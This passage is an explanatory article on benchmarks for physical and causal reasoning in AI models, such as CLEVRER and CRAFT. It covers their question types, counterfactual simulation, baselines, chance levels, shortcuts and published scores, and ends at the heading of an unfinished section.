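# Benchmarks for causal and physical reasoning in AI models: what tests of forces and interactions measure and whether they show understanding

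## What tests of physical and causal reasoning ask

Benchmarks for physical and causal reasoning are standard sets of test items about objects that move, collide, fall and come to rest. Researchers give the same items to many AI models and compare the scores. In a common design, each item has a short video clip, a written question about it and a stored answer. Developmental psychologists used similar scenes to study infants long before computer scientists used them to test models. Researchers disagree about what they can infer about a model from its score. A model may answer correctly because it tracks the objects and works out how they affect one another, or because it uses a method that has little to do with physics.

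Most of these tests evaluate vision-language models or video world models. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Typically, a video encoder converts a sample of the frames into numerical features, and a connector puts those features into a form that a language model can process alongside the question. Sampling can miss fast events such as collisions, and Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that no encoder can recover an event from a frame outside the sample. A video world model predicts how a scene will continue by generating video. Some closely related models predict only internal features of the missing frames, without generating images.

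### The kinds of question

A single scene can illustrate how the questions differ. A ball rolls down a ramp and hits a block on a ledge, and the block drops into a basket.

Descriptive questions are about what the clip shows, such as what colour the block is, how many objects end up in the basket, or whether the ball hit the block before or after leaving the ramp. Some can be answered from a single frame, while others require counting or knowing the order of events.

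An explanatory question is about which object or event was responsible for something that happened, such as the block's fall. The answer can include events before the last contact. If a second ball had set the first one rolling, that collision would also be part of the explanation.

For a predictive question, the tester stops the clip when the ball touches the block and asks whether the block will drop into the basket. The answer depends on properties that are not all equally easy to observe. In *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) distinguish properties visible in one frame, such as size, from those that appear only over time, such as speed, and those that appear only when objects interact, such as mass. A viewer can't tell the ball's mass from a picture unless the designers have made heavier objects larger, which the survey notes many benchmarks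 in effect do.

A counterfactual question comes after the whole clip and is about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether the block would have dropped into the basket if the ball had not been there. The change is usually the removal of an object, but *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also varies conditions such as friction, for instance by replacing an icy surface with a cobbled road. Some of its questions are about whether an event occurs at all, and others are about finer differences, such as whether an object stops just short of a mark or exactly on it.

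Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) introduced the four labels in *CLEVRER*, a benchmark of simulated objects that collide on a tabletop. They point out that predictive and counterfactual questions both require a model to reason about events it has not observed. When Melnik and colleagues sorted 16 benchmarks by these labels in 2023, CLEVRER was the only one with all four.

Causal verbs add further distinctions. *CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark with ramps and baskets much like the scene here, has questions built around eleven verbs in three groups, meaning roughly "cause", "enable" and "prevent". The questions draw on Force Dynamics Theory, an account from cognitive linguistics in which such verbs correspond to different patterns of force between two objects. The object that acts, here the ball, is called the affector, and the object it acts on, here the block, is called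 the patient.

In the original scene, the block stands still until the ball arrives, so the ball causes it to enter the basket. If the block is already sliding towards the basket, but too slowly to get there, and the ball pushes it over the edge, the ball enables it to enter. If the block is sliding fast enough to make it and the ball knocks it aside, the ball prevents it from entering. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) illustrates the contrast between causing and enabling with a fan that blows a toy boat into a buoy. The fan caused the collision if the boat was heading elsewhere, and enabled it if the boat was already heading for the buoy. The block ends up in the basket in both the "cause" and "enable" cases, so a viewer who checks only the final frame cannot tell which verb applies.

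### Why a counterfactual question needs more than a record

The clip shows only what happened with the ball present. The question is about what would have happened without it, so even a complete record of the clip, including every position and contact, would not contain those events.

The ramp scene shows this if a second ball follows the first one down. The first ball still hits the block, and the block drops, exactly as before. But if the first ball were removed, the block would still end up in the basket, because the second ball would strike it a moment later. The answer to the counterfactual question has changed, even though the contact between the first ball and the block is identical in the two scenes.

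Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, used pairs of clips with this structure to study people's causal judgments. In both clips of one pair, ball A struck ball B in the same way, and B missed a gate. Without the collision, B would have gone through the gate in one clip, but an obstacle would have stopped it in the other. Participants judged that A had prevented B from going through only in the clip without the obstacle. A theory that considered only the forces during the collision would predict the same judgment for both clips.

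Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped create the mathematics of causation, makes the point more generally in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He ranks questions on three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. Let X stand for whether the ball is on the ramp and Y for where the block ends up.

- Seeing: P(y | x) is the probability that the block lands in the basket, given that an observer sees a ball on the ramp. Enough clips will yield an estimate.
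- Doing: P(y | do(x)) is the probability of that outcome when someone steps in and puts the ball there or takes it away. Estimating it takes an experiment, or a causal model that can stand in for one.
- Imagining: P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome in fact y′. Here x′ and y′ are the ball's presence and the block's fall, x is the ball's absence, and y is the block still standing on its ledge.

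Information from one level is not enough to answer questions from a higher one. Even a controlled experiment is not enough to answer a counterfactual question because, as Pearl remarks, nobody can take patients who received a drug and rerun the trial on them without it. Answering a counterfactual question requires a model of how the outcome comes about.

People who build a test can simulate a scene to find out what would have happened without one of its objects, such as a ball. They use a physics engine, software that computes how objects move and collide from their positions, masses and velocities. They can delete the ball, run the engine again from an otherwise identical starting state and store the result as the correct answer. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) states that a counterfactual comparison needs two runs that share the same beginning. The model being tested usually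 receives only one of these runs and has to find a substitute for the other.

Gerstenberg argues that for people the substitute has three parts: a mental model of the scene, the ability to change one thing in that model, and the ability to simulate what follows. In the ramp example, a person pictures the scene, removes the ball and imagines what the block would do. His computational version adds random disturbances to the motion from the point where the imagined run departs from the real one, because people are unsure what would have happened. If ball B misses the gate in three of four such simulations without ball A, the program gives a 75% certainty that A caused B to go through, whereas a benchmark with yes-or-no answers can't record degrees of certainty.

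A counterfactual question also differs from a question about what would generally happen. In the experiments reported in *What would have happened?*, some participants judged whether a billiard ball would go through a gate if another ball were not present, and others judged whether it would have gone through. A block in front of the gate moved in some clips but not in others, and the two kinds of judgement differed. The same difference can arise in the ramp scene. Suppose the block is sliding towards the basket unaided, and a lid on the basket opens halfway through some runs. Someone predicting whether the block will go in must guess whether the lid will open. After watching the clip, they know whether it opened, and a counterfactual answer has to use that knowledge.

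### Four test formats

In video question answering, a model sees a clip and answers a written question about it, either by giving a word or number or by choosing among options. This format works for every kind of question above, because a written question can be about what would have happened as well as what did. It also tests several abilities at once, so a wrong answer about the ball and the block may come from misreading the question, missing the collision or misjudging what the collision would do.

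Other tests use little language and show clips of possible and impossible events. Psychologists developed this format, called "violation of expectation", for infants. They time how long a baby looks at each event and infer what the baby expected. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) gives the example of two clips in which a ball rolls behind a screen. The clips match except that in one the ball never reappears. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) groups its videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls along a path that may or may not have a brick across it. If the brick is there, the ball should hit it and change course, so passing straight through is impossible. Without the brick, the ball should keep going straight. Because each path is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a model gains nothing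 by always preferring straight lines.

A vision-language model can take this test by answering yes or no. For models that predict video, researchers compare the model's prediction with the frames that follow and treat the error as a measure of surprise, which should be larger for the impossible clip. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that when researchers add up the error over a large part of the image or a long stretch of time, as they usually do, they cannot tell whether it comes from the impossible event or from some other difference between the clips. It proposes marking where and when the evidence of the violation appears and measuring the error there. Peng and colleagues object more broadly that asking whether a clip is possible tests mainly shallow intuition. A model can reject a clip in which a ball passes through a block without being able to work out where the block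 would have gone if the ball had hit it.

In the third format, the model acts on the scene. In PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional puzzles from 2019, the player must place a ball so that one given object ends up touching another once the simulation starts. The ramp scene would become such a puzzle if the player had to choose where to put the ball so that the block lands in the basket. In Virtual Tools the player chooses one of three objects to place, and in I-PHYRE the player removes obstacles at the right moments while the simulation runs. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) adapted PHYRE, I-PHYRE and four other environments for vision-language models. It laid grids or labels over many of the images to make the objects easier to find, and it let models see their failed attempts before trying again. In one condition the model also had to write down what its action would change.

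Tasks that require a model to act test whether it can bring about an outcome, which belongs to Pearl's level of doing. A player who gets the block into the basket on the fourth try may have succeeded by correcting the first three attempts. That success alone does not show that the player could say what would have happened without the ball.

In the format suited to video world models, the tester supplies the opening of the scene, with the ball on its way down, and the model generates the rest. Physics-IQ and VideoPhy are benchmarks for generated video. Marking is harder than in question answering because several continuations may be acceptable. If the opening frames don't show the block's mass, for example, the block might fly into the basket or barely move. Wu and colleagues distinguish smooth video from video that is consistent with a possible world. If a block turns into a different block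 while out of view, every pair of neighbouring frames can look natural, although no real sequence of events would produce them. An abrupt cut breaks the smoothness but violates no physical law. Some benchmarks use vision-language models to judge generated clips, and Peng and colleagues built part of PhysVista to test how far such judges can be trusted.

Textbook physics problems instead test whether the solver can choose a formula and calculate. A student might read that a ball slides from rest down a frictionless ramp half a metre high and have to find its speed at the bottom, which the formula v = √(2gh) gives as about 3.1 metres per second. The text has already identified the object, given the height and ruled out friction. Peng and colleagues note that images in such exam-style benchmarks serve only as auxiliary cues, and Xu and colleagues describe the skills involved as recalling scientific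 knowledge and deducing results from a fixed context. Someone watching the ramp clip isn't given the height or the coefficient of friction, and usually doesn't need an exact speed. The viewer has to see that the ball reaches the block and judge whether the push is enough.

### Guessing, baselines and shortcuts

A percentage means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would get on the same measure. Chance is 50% for judging whether a single IntPhys 2 clip is possible or impossible. On CLEVRER's explanatory and counterfactual questions, random guessing gets about 50% of the individual options right but only 8 to 10% of the whole questions, because a question counts as correct only when the model judges every option correctly. In CRAFT, picking at random from all the answers in the benchmark scores about 5%, while picking from answers of the right type, such as a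 colour for a colour question or yes or no for a yes-or-no question, scores about 37%. A CRAFT score of 40% is therefore far above the first chance level but only slightly above the second.

Tasks that require a model to act have no such fixed chance score. In the DeepPHY version of PHYRE, a model chooses one of 25 grid cells and one of five ball sizes, which gives 125 combinations, and has up to ten attempts. If exactly one combination worked, ten different random picks would find it 8% of the time, and they would solve a puzzle with many solutions far more often. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the models with a player that acts at random.

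Two other reference points help explain a model's score. A blind baseline is a model that answers from the question alone, without the image or video. An oracle baseline is a model that receives a correct written account of the events instead. For the ramp, the account might read "The ball collides with the block; the block enters the basket." Ates and colleagues generated such accounts automatically from the simulator's log. If a model does much better with the account than with the clip, it probably has trouble interpreting the video. The account describes only a single run, however, so the oracle baseline must still work out what would have happened without the ball.

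Researchers use blind baselines to check for shortcuts, which are regularities in a test that let a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. If the block goes into the basket in nine of every ten clips that come with a question about whether it does, a model that always answers yes scores 90% on those questions without watching anything. To prevent this, Ates and colleagues tried to balance the answers across question types and scenes. Peng and colleagues kept the wording of most of their questions identical from clip to clip so that the text would not reveal the answer.

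A blind baseline cannot detect shortcuts that rely on the pictures. If the last frame shows the block in the basket with the ball beside it, "yes" is probably the right answer to whether the ball caused it to go in, and a model could give that answer without following the collision. To control for such cases, Wu and colleagues list giving the model a single frame or shuffling the frames, then checking how far its score drops. A large drop is evidence that the model was using the sequence of events. But it doesn't show whether the model worked out how the block would have behaved alone or had learned from many similar clips that the answer is usually "yes" when a block moves just after a ball touches it. A model can therefore answer correctly without the ability being tested, which is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

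## How CLEVRER and CRAFT turn simulated collisions into causal questions

CLEVRER and CRAFT both start with a physics engine. Other software turns the simulated motion into a video clip and a log of events, and the model is given only the clip. A script then writes questions about the clip and works out the correct answers from the log, so nobody has to watch or label the clips.

Simulated benchmarks cover a limited range of subjects. *CausalVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about real-world video, describes the physical reasoning questions from simulators as "narrow". But nobody can rerun a filmed event with one object missing, so the answer to a counterfactual question about real footage depends on somebody's judgment.

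### CLEVRER's clips

Each object in CLEVRER is a cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. No two objects in a clip share the same one of these 48 combinations, so a phrase like "the blue rubber cube" always refers to a single object. All the objects are the same size, which keeps them from bouncing upwards when they collide. The log records three kinds of event: an object enters the scene, an object leaves it, or two objects collide.

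Objects with random starting positions would often miss each other. Yi and colleagues therefore began each scene with one moving object and added a second, choosing its position and velocity so that it would hit the first. They repeated this step to build chains of collisions, and discarded any run in which the same two objects collided more than once.

The Bullet physics engine simulated seven seconds of motion for each scene. The researchers rendered only the first five seconds, at 25 frames per second, and kept the last two for predictive questions. The dataset has 20,000 clips, with 10,000 for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing.

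Yi and colleagues also arranged the events of each clip in a causal graph, a network of arrows from causes to effects. An event counts as a cause of the next event involving the same object, so if a sphere hits a cube and the cube then hits a cylinder, the first collision counts as a cause of the second. An object counts as a cause of the first event it takes part in. An event's "ancestors" are all the objects and events that lead to it through a chain of arrows.

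### CLEVRER's questions

The dataset has 305,280 questions, and almost three quarters of them are descriptive.

| Question type | Number | Share | Form of the answer | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | 72% | One word | Objects and events in the clip |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | 11% | Up to four options to accept or reject | Ancestors in the causal graph |
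| Predictive | 14,298 | 5% | Two options to accept or reject | Events after the clip ends |
| Counterfactual | 37,253 | 12% | Up to four options to accept or reject | Events that would occur under the changed condition, such as one object's removal |

Only about 17% of the questions are predictive or counterfactual, the two types that ask about unobserved events. The descriptive questions still require more than one frame of video, because Yi and colleagues left out any about fixed properties that a single frame would reveal. Descriptive questions have 21 possible answers: the numbers from zero to five, yes, no, two materials, three shapes and eight colours.

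Each question has a short program that computes its answer. To find how many spheres are moving when the video ends, the program starts with a list of all the objects, keeps only the spheres, then keeps only those still moving in the last frame, and counts them.

Each option in a multiple-choice question is judged using two programs, one for the option and one for the question. Suppose the question is which event will happen if the rubber sphere is removed, and one option is that the cube collides with the metal sphere. The option's program finds that collision in a list of possible events. The question's program then checks whether the collision is in the set of events that would occur without the rubber sphere, and returns yes or no. Explanatory and predictive questions end with the same check on a different set, which contains the ancestors of an event for explanatory questions and the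 events after the clip for predictive ones.

The script therefore derives an explanatory answer from a single run. It traces the arrows back from an event without testing whether the event would have happened anyway. A light touch that hardly changed the cube's path counts as an ancestor of its next collision, just as a hard blow would.

A script generated the questions by filling in templates with the colours, materials and shapes of the objects in a clip. It listed every question the templates allowed, then sampled from the list so that the answers within each question type were evenly spread and right and wrong options were about equally common.

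### Scores by option and by question

For the three multiple-choice question types, Yi and colleagues report per-option accuracy, which scores each option separately, and per-question accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model judges every option correctly.

Per-option and per-question accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a model judges 87% of options correctly, each question has three options, and mistakes on different options are independent. The model would then get about 66% of whole questions right (0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87). With four options per question, it would get about 57% right.

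The per-question score also depends on how the mistakes are spread across questions. A thousand questions with three options each contain 3,000 options, and a model that is right on 87% of them makes 390 mistakes. If every mistake falls in a different question, 390 questions are wrong and the per-question score is 61%. If the mistakes come in threes, only 130 questions are wrong and the score is 87%. Mistakes might well fall in the same question, because a model that misses one collision can misjudge every option that depends on it.

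The system Yi and colleagues built for CLEVRER, which combines an object detector and a learned predictor of motion with programs like those above, made clustered errors of this kind on explanatory questions. It got 87.6% of options and 79.6% of whole questions right, but if its errors had been independent across the three or four options, it would have got 67% or less of whole questions right. On predictive questions, which have two options, it got 82.9% of options and 68.7% of whole questions right, as expected if its errors were independent.

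Guessing also produces different scores on the two measures. On predictive questions, random verdicts got 50.7% of options and 25.5% of whole questions right. A baseline that always gave the same verdict got exactly half the options and no whole questions right, which means that every predictive question pairs an event that happens with one that does not. The models of 2019 judged each option separately and could not use this pattern. A vision-language model that reads both options together could pick one at random, so its chance level on whole questions is 50% instead of about 25%.

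A model can do better than random guessing on individual options but worse on whole questions. A network that read only the question got 53.8% of counterfactual options right but only 3.1% of whole questions, compared with 10.3% for random guessing. A model that tends to accept or reject all of a question's options together would produce this result, because nearly every counterfactual question has both right and wrong options.

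MAC, a network designed for visual reasoning in several steps, was one of the first models tested on CLEVRER. It answered 85.6% of descriptive questions correctly but got every option right on only 13.7% of counterfactual questions. It judged 59.5% of explanatory options correctly, about the same as the network that saw no video (59.7%). Yet its average over all test questions would be about 65% if they have the same mix of the four types as the full dataset. When Yi and colleagues gave MAC outlines and labels for the objects in each frame, the share of counterfactual questions it got fully right rose to 25.1%. They concluded that models need to represent separate objects to answer causal questions.

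### CRAFT's scenes and second runs

Ates and colleagues posted the first version of CRAFT in 2020 and published it in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2022. An early version had ten scene layouts and about 3,000 clips. The final version has 20 layouts, 9,917 clips and 57,524 questions, which took the scripts about 51 hours to generate.

CRAFT's scenes are two-dimensional, and objects fall as well as collide. Each layout combines ramps, platforms, walls, a button, a basket and the ground, all drawn in black. The positions and angles of these parts vary slightly from clip to clip, and Ates and colleagues point out that even small shifts can change how the objects move. The moving objects are cubes, triangles and circles in two sizes and eight colours. Each clip lasts ten seconds.

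The simulation runs on Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional scenes. Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues describe extending the engine in *CRAFT Box2D*, the simulator's public code, so that objects have colours and each step can produce an image. The code also exports the settings, objects and scene information as data, which the question generator uses.

The log contains six types of event: the start and end of the simulation, collisions, the beginning and end of a touch, and entry into the basket. Ates and colleagues recorded touches separately to distinguish collisions from other contact, such as an object rolling along a ramp or two objects moving together. They joined the events in a causal graph, again with arrows between events that share an object, and stored the state of every object at the start and end.

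The scripts then simulated the scene again once for each moving object, with only that object removed. A scene with five moving objects therefore has six runs, each with its own log. The dataset includes these extra runs, but a model being tested receives only the original clip and the question.

### One question from simulation to answer

One of the sample questions in CRAFT is whether the small brown sphere causes the tiny yellow box to enter the basket. Its program is public, and an invented scene can show how it works. Suppose a small yellow cube rests on a platform above the basket. A small brown circle rolls down a ramp and knocks the cube in, and a large blue triangle also falls into the basket without touching either of them. The program does the following:

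1. It finds the two objects. "Sphere", "tiny" and "box" are synonyms that the question generator chose at random for "circle", "small" and "cube", so the program looks for a small brown circle, the affector, and a small yellow cube, the patient.
2. It lists the objects that entered the basket in the original run: the cube and the triangle.
3. It lists the objects that entered the basket in the run without the circle: only the triangle.
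4. It subtracts the second list from the first. The cube remains, because it went in only when the circle was there.
5. It checks that the patient is among the remaining objects.
6. It checks that the patient was at rest when the simulation began, which is how CRAFT tells "cause" from "enable".
7. It returns "yes", because an object has passed every check.

A small change to the scene could make the answer "no". If the triangle would have knocked the cube in anyway, the cube would be on both lists and step 4 would remove it. If the cube had been moving at the start, step 6 would remove it.

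The program doesn't check whether the circle touched the cube. If the circle had hit another object that then hit the cube, the answer would still be "yes" as long as the cube stayed out of the basket in the run without the circle. CLEVRER's explanatory questions, by contrast, depend on the chain of events in the original run and don't require a second run.

For a "prevent" question, the program subtracts the lists in the opposite order to find objects that enter the basket only when the affector is missing. Some counterfactual questions are simpler and depend only on the second run, such as whether the triangle will enter the basket without the circle. Others involve several runs, such as whether a given object will enter the basket if any one of the other objects is removed.

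### Balanced answers and unseen layouts

Before finishing the dataset, Ates and colleagues deleted questions whose answers changed when they slightly altered the starting conditions. They then balanced the answers by deleting questions with very common answers.

The balancing worked well against a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer of the right type, which scored 49.28% on causal questions and 47.17% on counterfactual ones in CRAFT's harder test. It worked less well against an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and could learn from the wording. The LSTM scored 56.24% on the counterfactual questions without access to the clips. The scores do not show which words or phrases helped it.

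CRAFT has an easy and a hard test setting, and in both, the test clips are not in the training data. In the easy setting, training and test clips can come from the same 20 layouts, so a model may have trained on many clips with the same ramp and basket as a test clip, though with different objects and slightly different positions. The hard setting uses 12 layouts for training, four for tuning and four for testing, so every test clip has a layout that is new to the model. Each setting has about 35,000 training questions and 11,000 to 12,000 test questions.

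### What the first models scored on CRAFT

The published CRAFT results are dated. Ates and colleagues trained small networks on the benchmark's own questions, and all of those networks are older than today's vision-language models. The video models received five frames per second at 112 by 112 pixels. The comparisons are still useful because models took the same test with no video, one frame, the whole clip or a written account of the events.

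The table gives percentages of correct answers in the hard setting. "Causal" covers the questions about causing, enabling and preventing.

| What the model received | Model | Causal | Counterfactual | Descriptive | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | LSTM | 52.51 | 56.24 | 37.25 | 44.52 |
| Question only | BERT | 49.28 | 52.12 | 36.52 | 42.52 |
| Question and first frame | MAC-F | 51.86 | 53.50 | 42.12 | 46.55 |
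| Question and video | LSTM-CNN-V | 51.86 | 54.89 | 41.36 | 46.50 |
| Question and video | MAC-V | 51.22 | 54.71 | 42.94 | 47.31 |
| Question and video | TVQA+ | 51.00 | 55.12 | 39.09 | 45.12 |
| Question and written events | LSTM-D | 51.93 | 56.00 | 59.57 | 57.64 |
| Question and written events | BERT-D | 66.33 | 79.34 | 91.30 | 84.90 |

No model with access to the video beat the blind LSTM on causal or counterfactual questions. The best video scores were 51.86% on causal questions and 55.12% on counterfactual ones, compared with 52.51% and 56.24% for the LSTM. These differences are too small to show that the video did any harm. The hard test has roughly 1,400 causal questions, a figure inferred from the percentages, and the gap on them is nine questions. On causal questions with a yes-or-no answer, the video models scored between 50.60% and 53.57%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

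Even the overall scores in the hard setting don't quite support the statement by Ates and colleagues that the text-only models performed worst, as they had expected. The blind LSTM, a text-only model, scored 44.52%, higher than two models that saw the video. TVQA, a network originally designed for questions about television clips, scored 43.46%, and G-SWM, which predicts the motion of separate objects, scored 42.47%.

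#### Familiar and unfamiliar layouts

In the easy setting, where the layouts were familiar, the video did help on counterfactual questions. LSTM-CNN-V, which combines an LSTM with video features, scored 61.42%, compared with 53.14% for the blind LSTM. In the hard setting, its score fell to 54.89% and its lead disappeared. On causal questions, LSTM-CNN-V scored only slightly higher than the blind LSTM even in the easy setting, at 54.65% compared with 53.04%.

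The model may have learned where objects tend to end up in a particular layout, without learning how ramps and collisions work in general. Results from a version given only the first frame, which shows the layout but none of the later collisions, support this reading. This version scored 49.07% overall in the easy setting, several points above the blind LSTM. With new layouts it fell to 40.64%, below the blind LSTM. Layout information helped only when the same layout had appeared in training.

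Another possibility is that the four test layouts in the hard setting happened to have harder questions, but models that never saw an image had similar overall scores in both settings. The blind LSTM scored 44.69% in the easy setting and 44.52% in the hard one, and BERT-D, a language model given a written account of the events, scored 86.20% and 84.90%. However, BERT-D fell from 69.07% to 52.18% on counterfactual questions that required counting, so some questions about the new layouts were harder even for a model that did not have to interpret the video.

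#### Written events in place of the video

The oracle models, LSTM-D and BERT-D, received the question and a list of sentences describing the events in chronological order. The list covered the start and end of the simulation, collisions and entries into the basket. It left out touches, as well as events involving ramps, platforms and walls.

The effect of the list is clearest for BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, because Ates and colleagues tested it with and without the written events. Adding the events raised its descriptive score by about 55 percentage points, its counterfactual score by 27 and its causal score by 17. Most descriptive questions became easy once the events were in words. For example, BERT-D, the version given the events, scored 98.37% on questions about the colour of an object in a collision.

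LSTM-D did not benefit in the same way. Its descriptive score was 22 points higher than the blind LSTM's, but its causal and counterfactual scores were slightly lower. It had an accurate list of the collisions but could not use it to answer causal questions. A video model could therefore detect the collisions and still score no higher than the blind LSTM on these questions.

BERT-D scored 66.33% on causal questions, close to the human participants' 71.27%. The written account it was given is accurate but incomplete. BERT-D scored only 49.27% on questions about how many objects were moving or at rest at the end of the clip, probably because a list of collisions and basket entries does not contain that information. If the list also omits whether the patient was moving at the start, BERT-D lacked a fact that CRAFT uses to distinguish "cause" from "enable". It certainly lacked the second run.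 Some of its errors on causal questions may therefore be due to missing information and others to poor reasoning, and the causal score does not separate them.

BERT-D did better on counterfactual questions, at 79.34%. Many of these may allow a shortcut. If the list shows no contact between the removed object and the one in the question, a model can usually answer correctly by repeating what happened in the original run.

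### How the averages mislead

BERT-D's overall score of 84.90% is nearly 19 points higher than its causal score, because the overall score counts every test question equally and most are descriptive. The hard test has roughly 7,000 descriptive questions, 3,400 counterfactual ones and 1,400 causal ones. The causal questions, which cover causing, enabling and preventing, are what CRAFT added to earlier benchmarks, but they make up only about 12% of the total, so a model could get them all wrong and still score 88%.

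The same weighting makes the video models look better at causal reasoning than they were. MAC-V had the highest overall score of any model that used the video, 2.8 points above the blind LSTM, but all of that lead came from descriptive questions, which are about what the clips showed. Its advantage on those questions added 3.4 points to the average, while its slightly lower scores on the other two categories took away 0.6.

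The category scores can mislead as well. Nearly nine in ten counterfactual questions in the hard test have a yes-or-no answer, and on these the blind LSTM beat MAC-V by 60.45% to 57.40%. The rest require a number, such as how many objects will enter the basket if a given object is removed. On those, MAC-V won by 35.19% to 25.73%, a difference of about 39 questions out of 412. Watching the clip clearly helped with the counting questions, but removing one object often leaves most of the other events unchanged. A model could therefore improve its score by counting what happened in the original clip, without working out what the removal would change.

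Descriptive scores have a similar problem. On questions about the colour of an object that another object first or last collides with, MAC-F scored 34.15%, although it was given only the first frame, which could not show the collision. It could have improved its guesses by choosing colours present in the scene. MAC-V, which was given the whole clip, scored 16.33%, only a little above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours. The two versions used different networks to process images, and the one for video apparently passed on little information about colour. MAC-V's errors on these questions may therefore reveal more about that network than about the model's ability to follow a collision.

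### Missing results for current models

In their December 2023 survey, Melnik and colleagues found no solutions to CRAFT other than the original paper's baselines. A limited search in late 2026 found no results for current vision-language models. CRAFT's published scores are therefore evidence only about small networks from around 2020. The clips, questions and answers have been public since 2021, so anyone testing a current model would need to check whether it had seen them in training.

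## Three views of what a high score shows

Suppose a current vision-language model correctly answered 95% of CRAFT's causal questions about clips it had never seen. Researchers would still disagree about what the score showed. Some would conclude that the model understands how the objects affect one another, because reliable answers across varied scenes constitute understanding or are at least the best evidence of it (the prediction view). Others would suspect that the model had found regularities that happen to produce right answers (the shortcut view). Others would ask what "understanding" means here and whether anyone had designed the test to measure it (the measurement view). One person can hold parts of all three views.

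### The prediction view

Motamed, Culp and colleagues set out the case that models can learn physics by watching, then test it, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, the paper that introduced Physics-IQ. Video models learn by predicting how clips continue, and supporters argue that they can hardly do this well without picking up how objects move, that things fall down and not up, and that juice changes the colour of a glass of water. They point out that language models learned a great deal from the equally simple task of predicting the next piece of text. They also cite neuroscience theories that the brain constantly predicts upcoming sensory input.

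However, some accurate predictions are not evidence of understanding. A model could continue a clip of falling dominoes by reproducing the many similar clips in its training data. Motamed and colleagues therefore filmed unusual scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The dominoes beyond the duck should stay upright, but a model that copied a typical clip would show them falling. The researchers regard such scenes as tests of true understanding because a model cannot predict them from memorised patterns. Counterfactual questions like those in CLEVRER and CRAFT go further by asking about events that nobody has filmed.

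Research on people suggests how such predictions might be made. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental mechanism similar to the software that moves objects in video games. It starts with a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, including the objects' shapes, positions and masses, and works out what happens next in small steps of time. Because the viewer is unsure of the exact positions and forces, the mechanism runs more than once from slightly different starting states and combines the results. The variation in people's answers suggested that they use only about three to seven runs.

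In the first of five experiments, 13 people looked at towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. A program implementing the proposed mechanism added small random errors to the blocks' positions and slight random pushes. Its ratings correlated at 0.92 with the average human ratings. Without the random errors and pushes, the program computed what each tower would actually do, and the correlation fell to 0.64. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but both people and the program with random errors rated it among the least stable.

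Later experiments used the same program for other judgments: which way a tower would fall, how heavy and light blocks would change the result, and whether more red or yellow blocks would drop off a table after a bump. Its answers correlated with people's at between about 0.8 and 0.9. Battaglia and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, in which people judge from learned features of the picture, such as the tower's height, without simulating anything, and found that it did worse in every experiment.

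They also have a more general objection to that explanation. A set of learned features would have to cover the huge variety of everyday scenes, yet be small enough for a person to learn from limited experience. The person would also need to know which features to use in an unfamiliar situation. A simulator that works from general rules of motion has neither problem. If the same reasoning holds for AI models, success on many different tasks is much better evidence of understanding than a very high score on one.

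Battaglia and colleagues gave the program the true positions of the blocks with errors added, so it had an advantage over any model that takes a video test, because it never had to interpret an image. A close match with human answers also doesn't establish how people produce them. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that people's predictions match those of noisy simulations, but points out that reasoning from rules could be about as general if the rules covered physical behaviour common to many scenes.

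How much this matters depends on the form of the prediction view. If understanding is just reliable prediction, a model that applies rules understands as well as one that simulates. But if reliable prediction is only evidence of understanding, researchers who looked inside a model and found a crude trick could withdraw their judgment that it understands.

### Competence and performance

The prediction view also has to account for failure. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. Someone who knows the grammar may still garble a sentence when tired. Similarly, a model may answer a question about a collision wrongly because it misperceived the scene or the question format was odd, even if it knows how collisions work.

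Psychologists once drew the wrong conclusion about people for this reason. In early experiments described in *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, participants often expected an object moving along a curved path to keep curving once nothing guided it. Such errors seemed to show that human intuition was incompatible with Newton's laws, but later work traced some of them to the demands of the experiments. Battaglia and colleagues add that people are often very accurate with concrete moving scenes, and that most participants answered correctly even in the early studies. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* notes that people who misjudge a sparse display can still time their muscles correctly to catch balls of different masses falling from different heights.

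A model can also score low for reasons other than poor physical reasoning. Its video encoder may skip the frame in which two objects touch, or it may give the right answer in a form that the marking script rejects. In a video generation test, Motamed and colleagues prompted Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to keep the camera still, but it often cut to a new shot. Their scoring compares where and when things move in the generated and real videos, so a cut lowers the score even if the objects in each shot move correctly. They expected a version of Sora that followed the instruction to score substantially higher.

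Without further tests, people could excuse any failure as "only a performance error". Anyone who makes this excuse has to predict something testable, such as that the errors will disappear once the tester removes the obstacle. CRAFT's oracle baselines are a test of this kind, and LSTM-D still made errors on causal questions.

A system can pass a test without having the competence being tested, or fail despite having it.

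### The shortcut view

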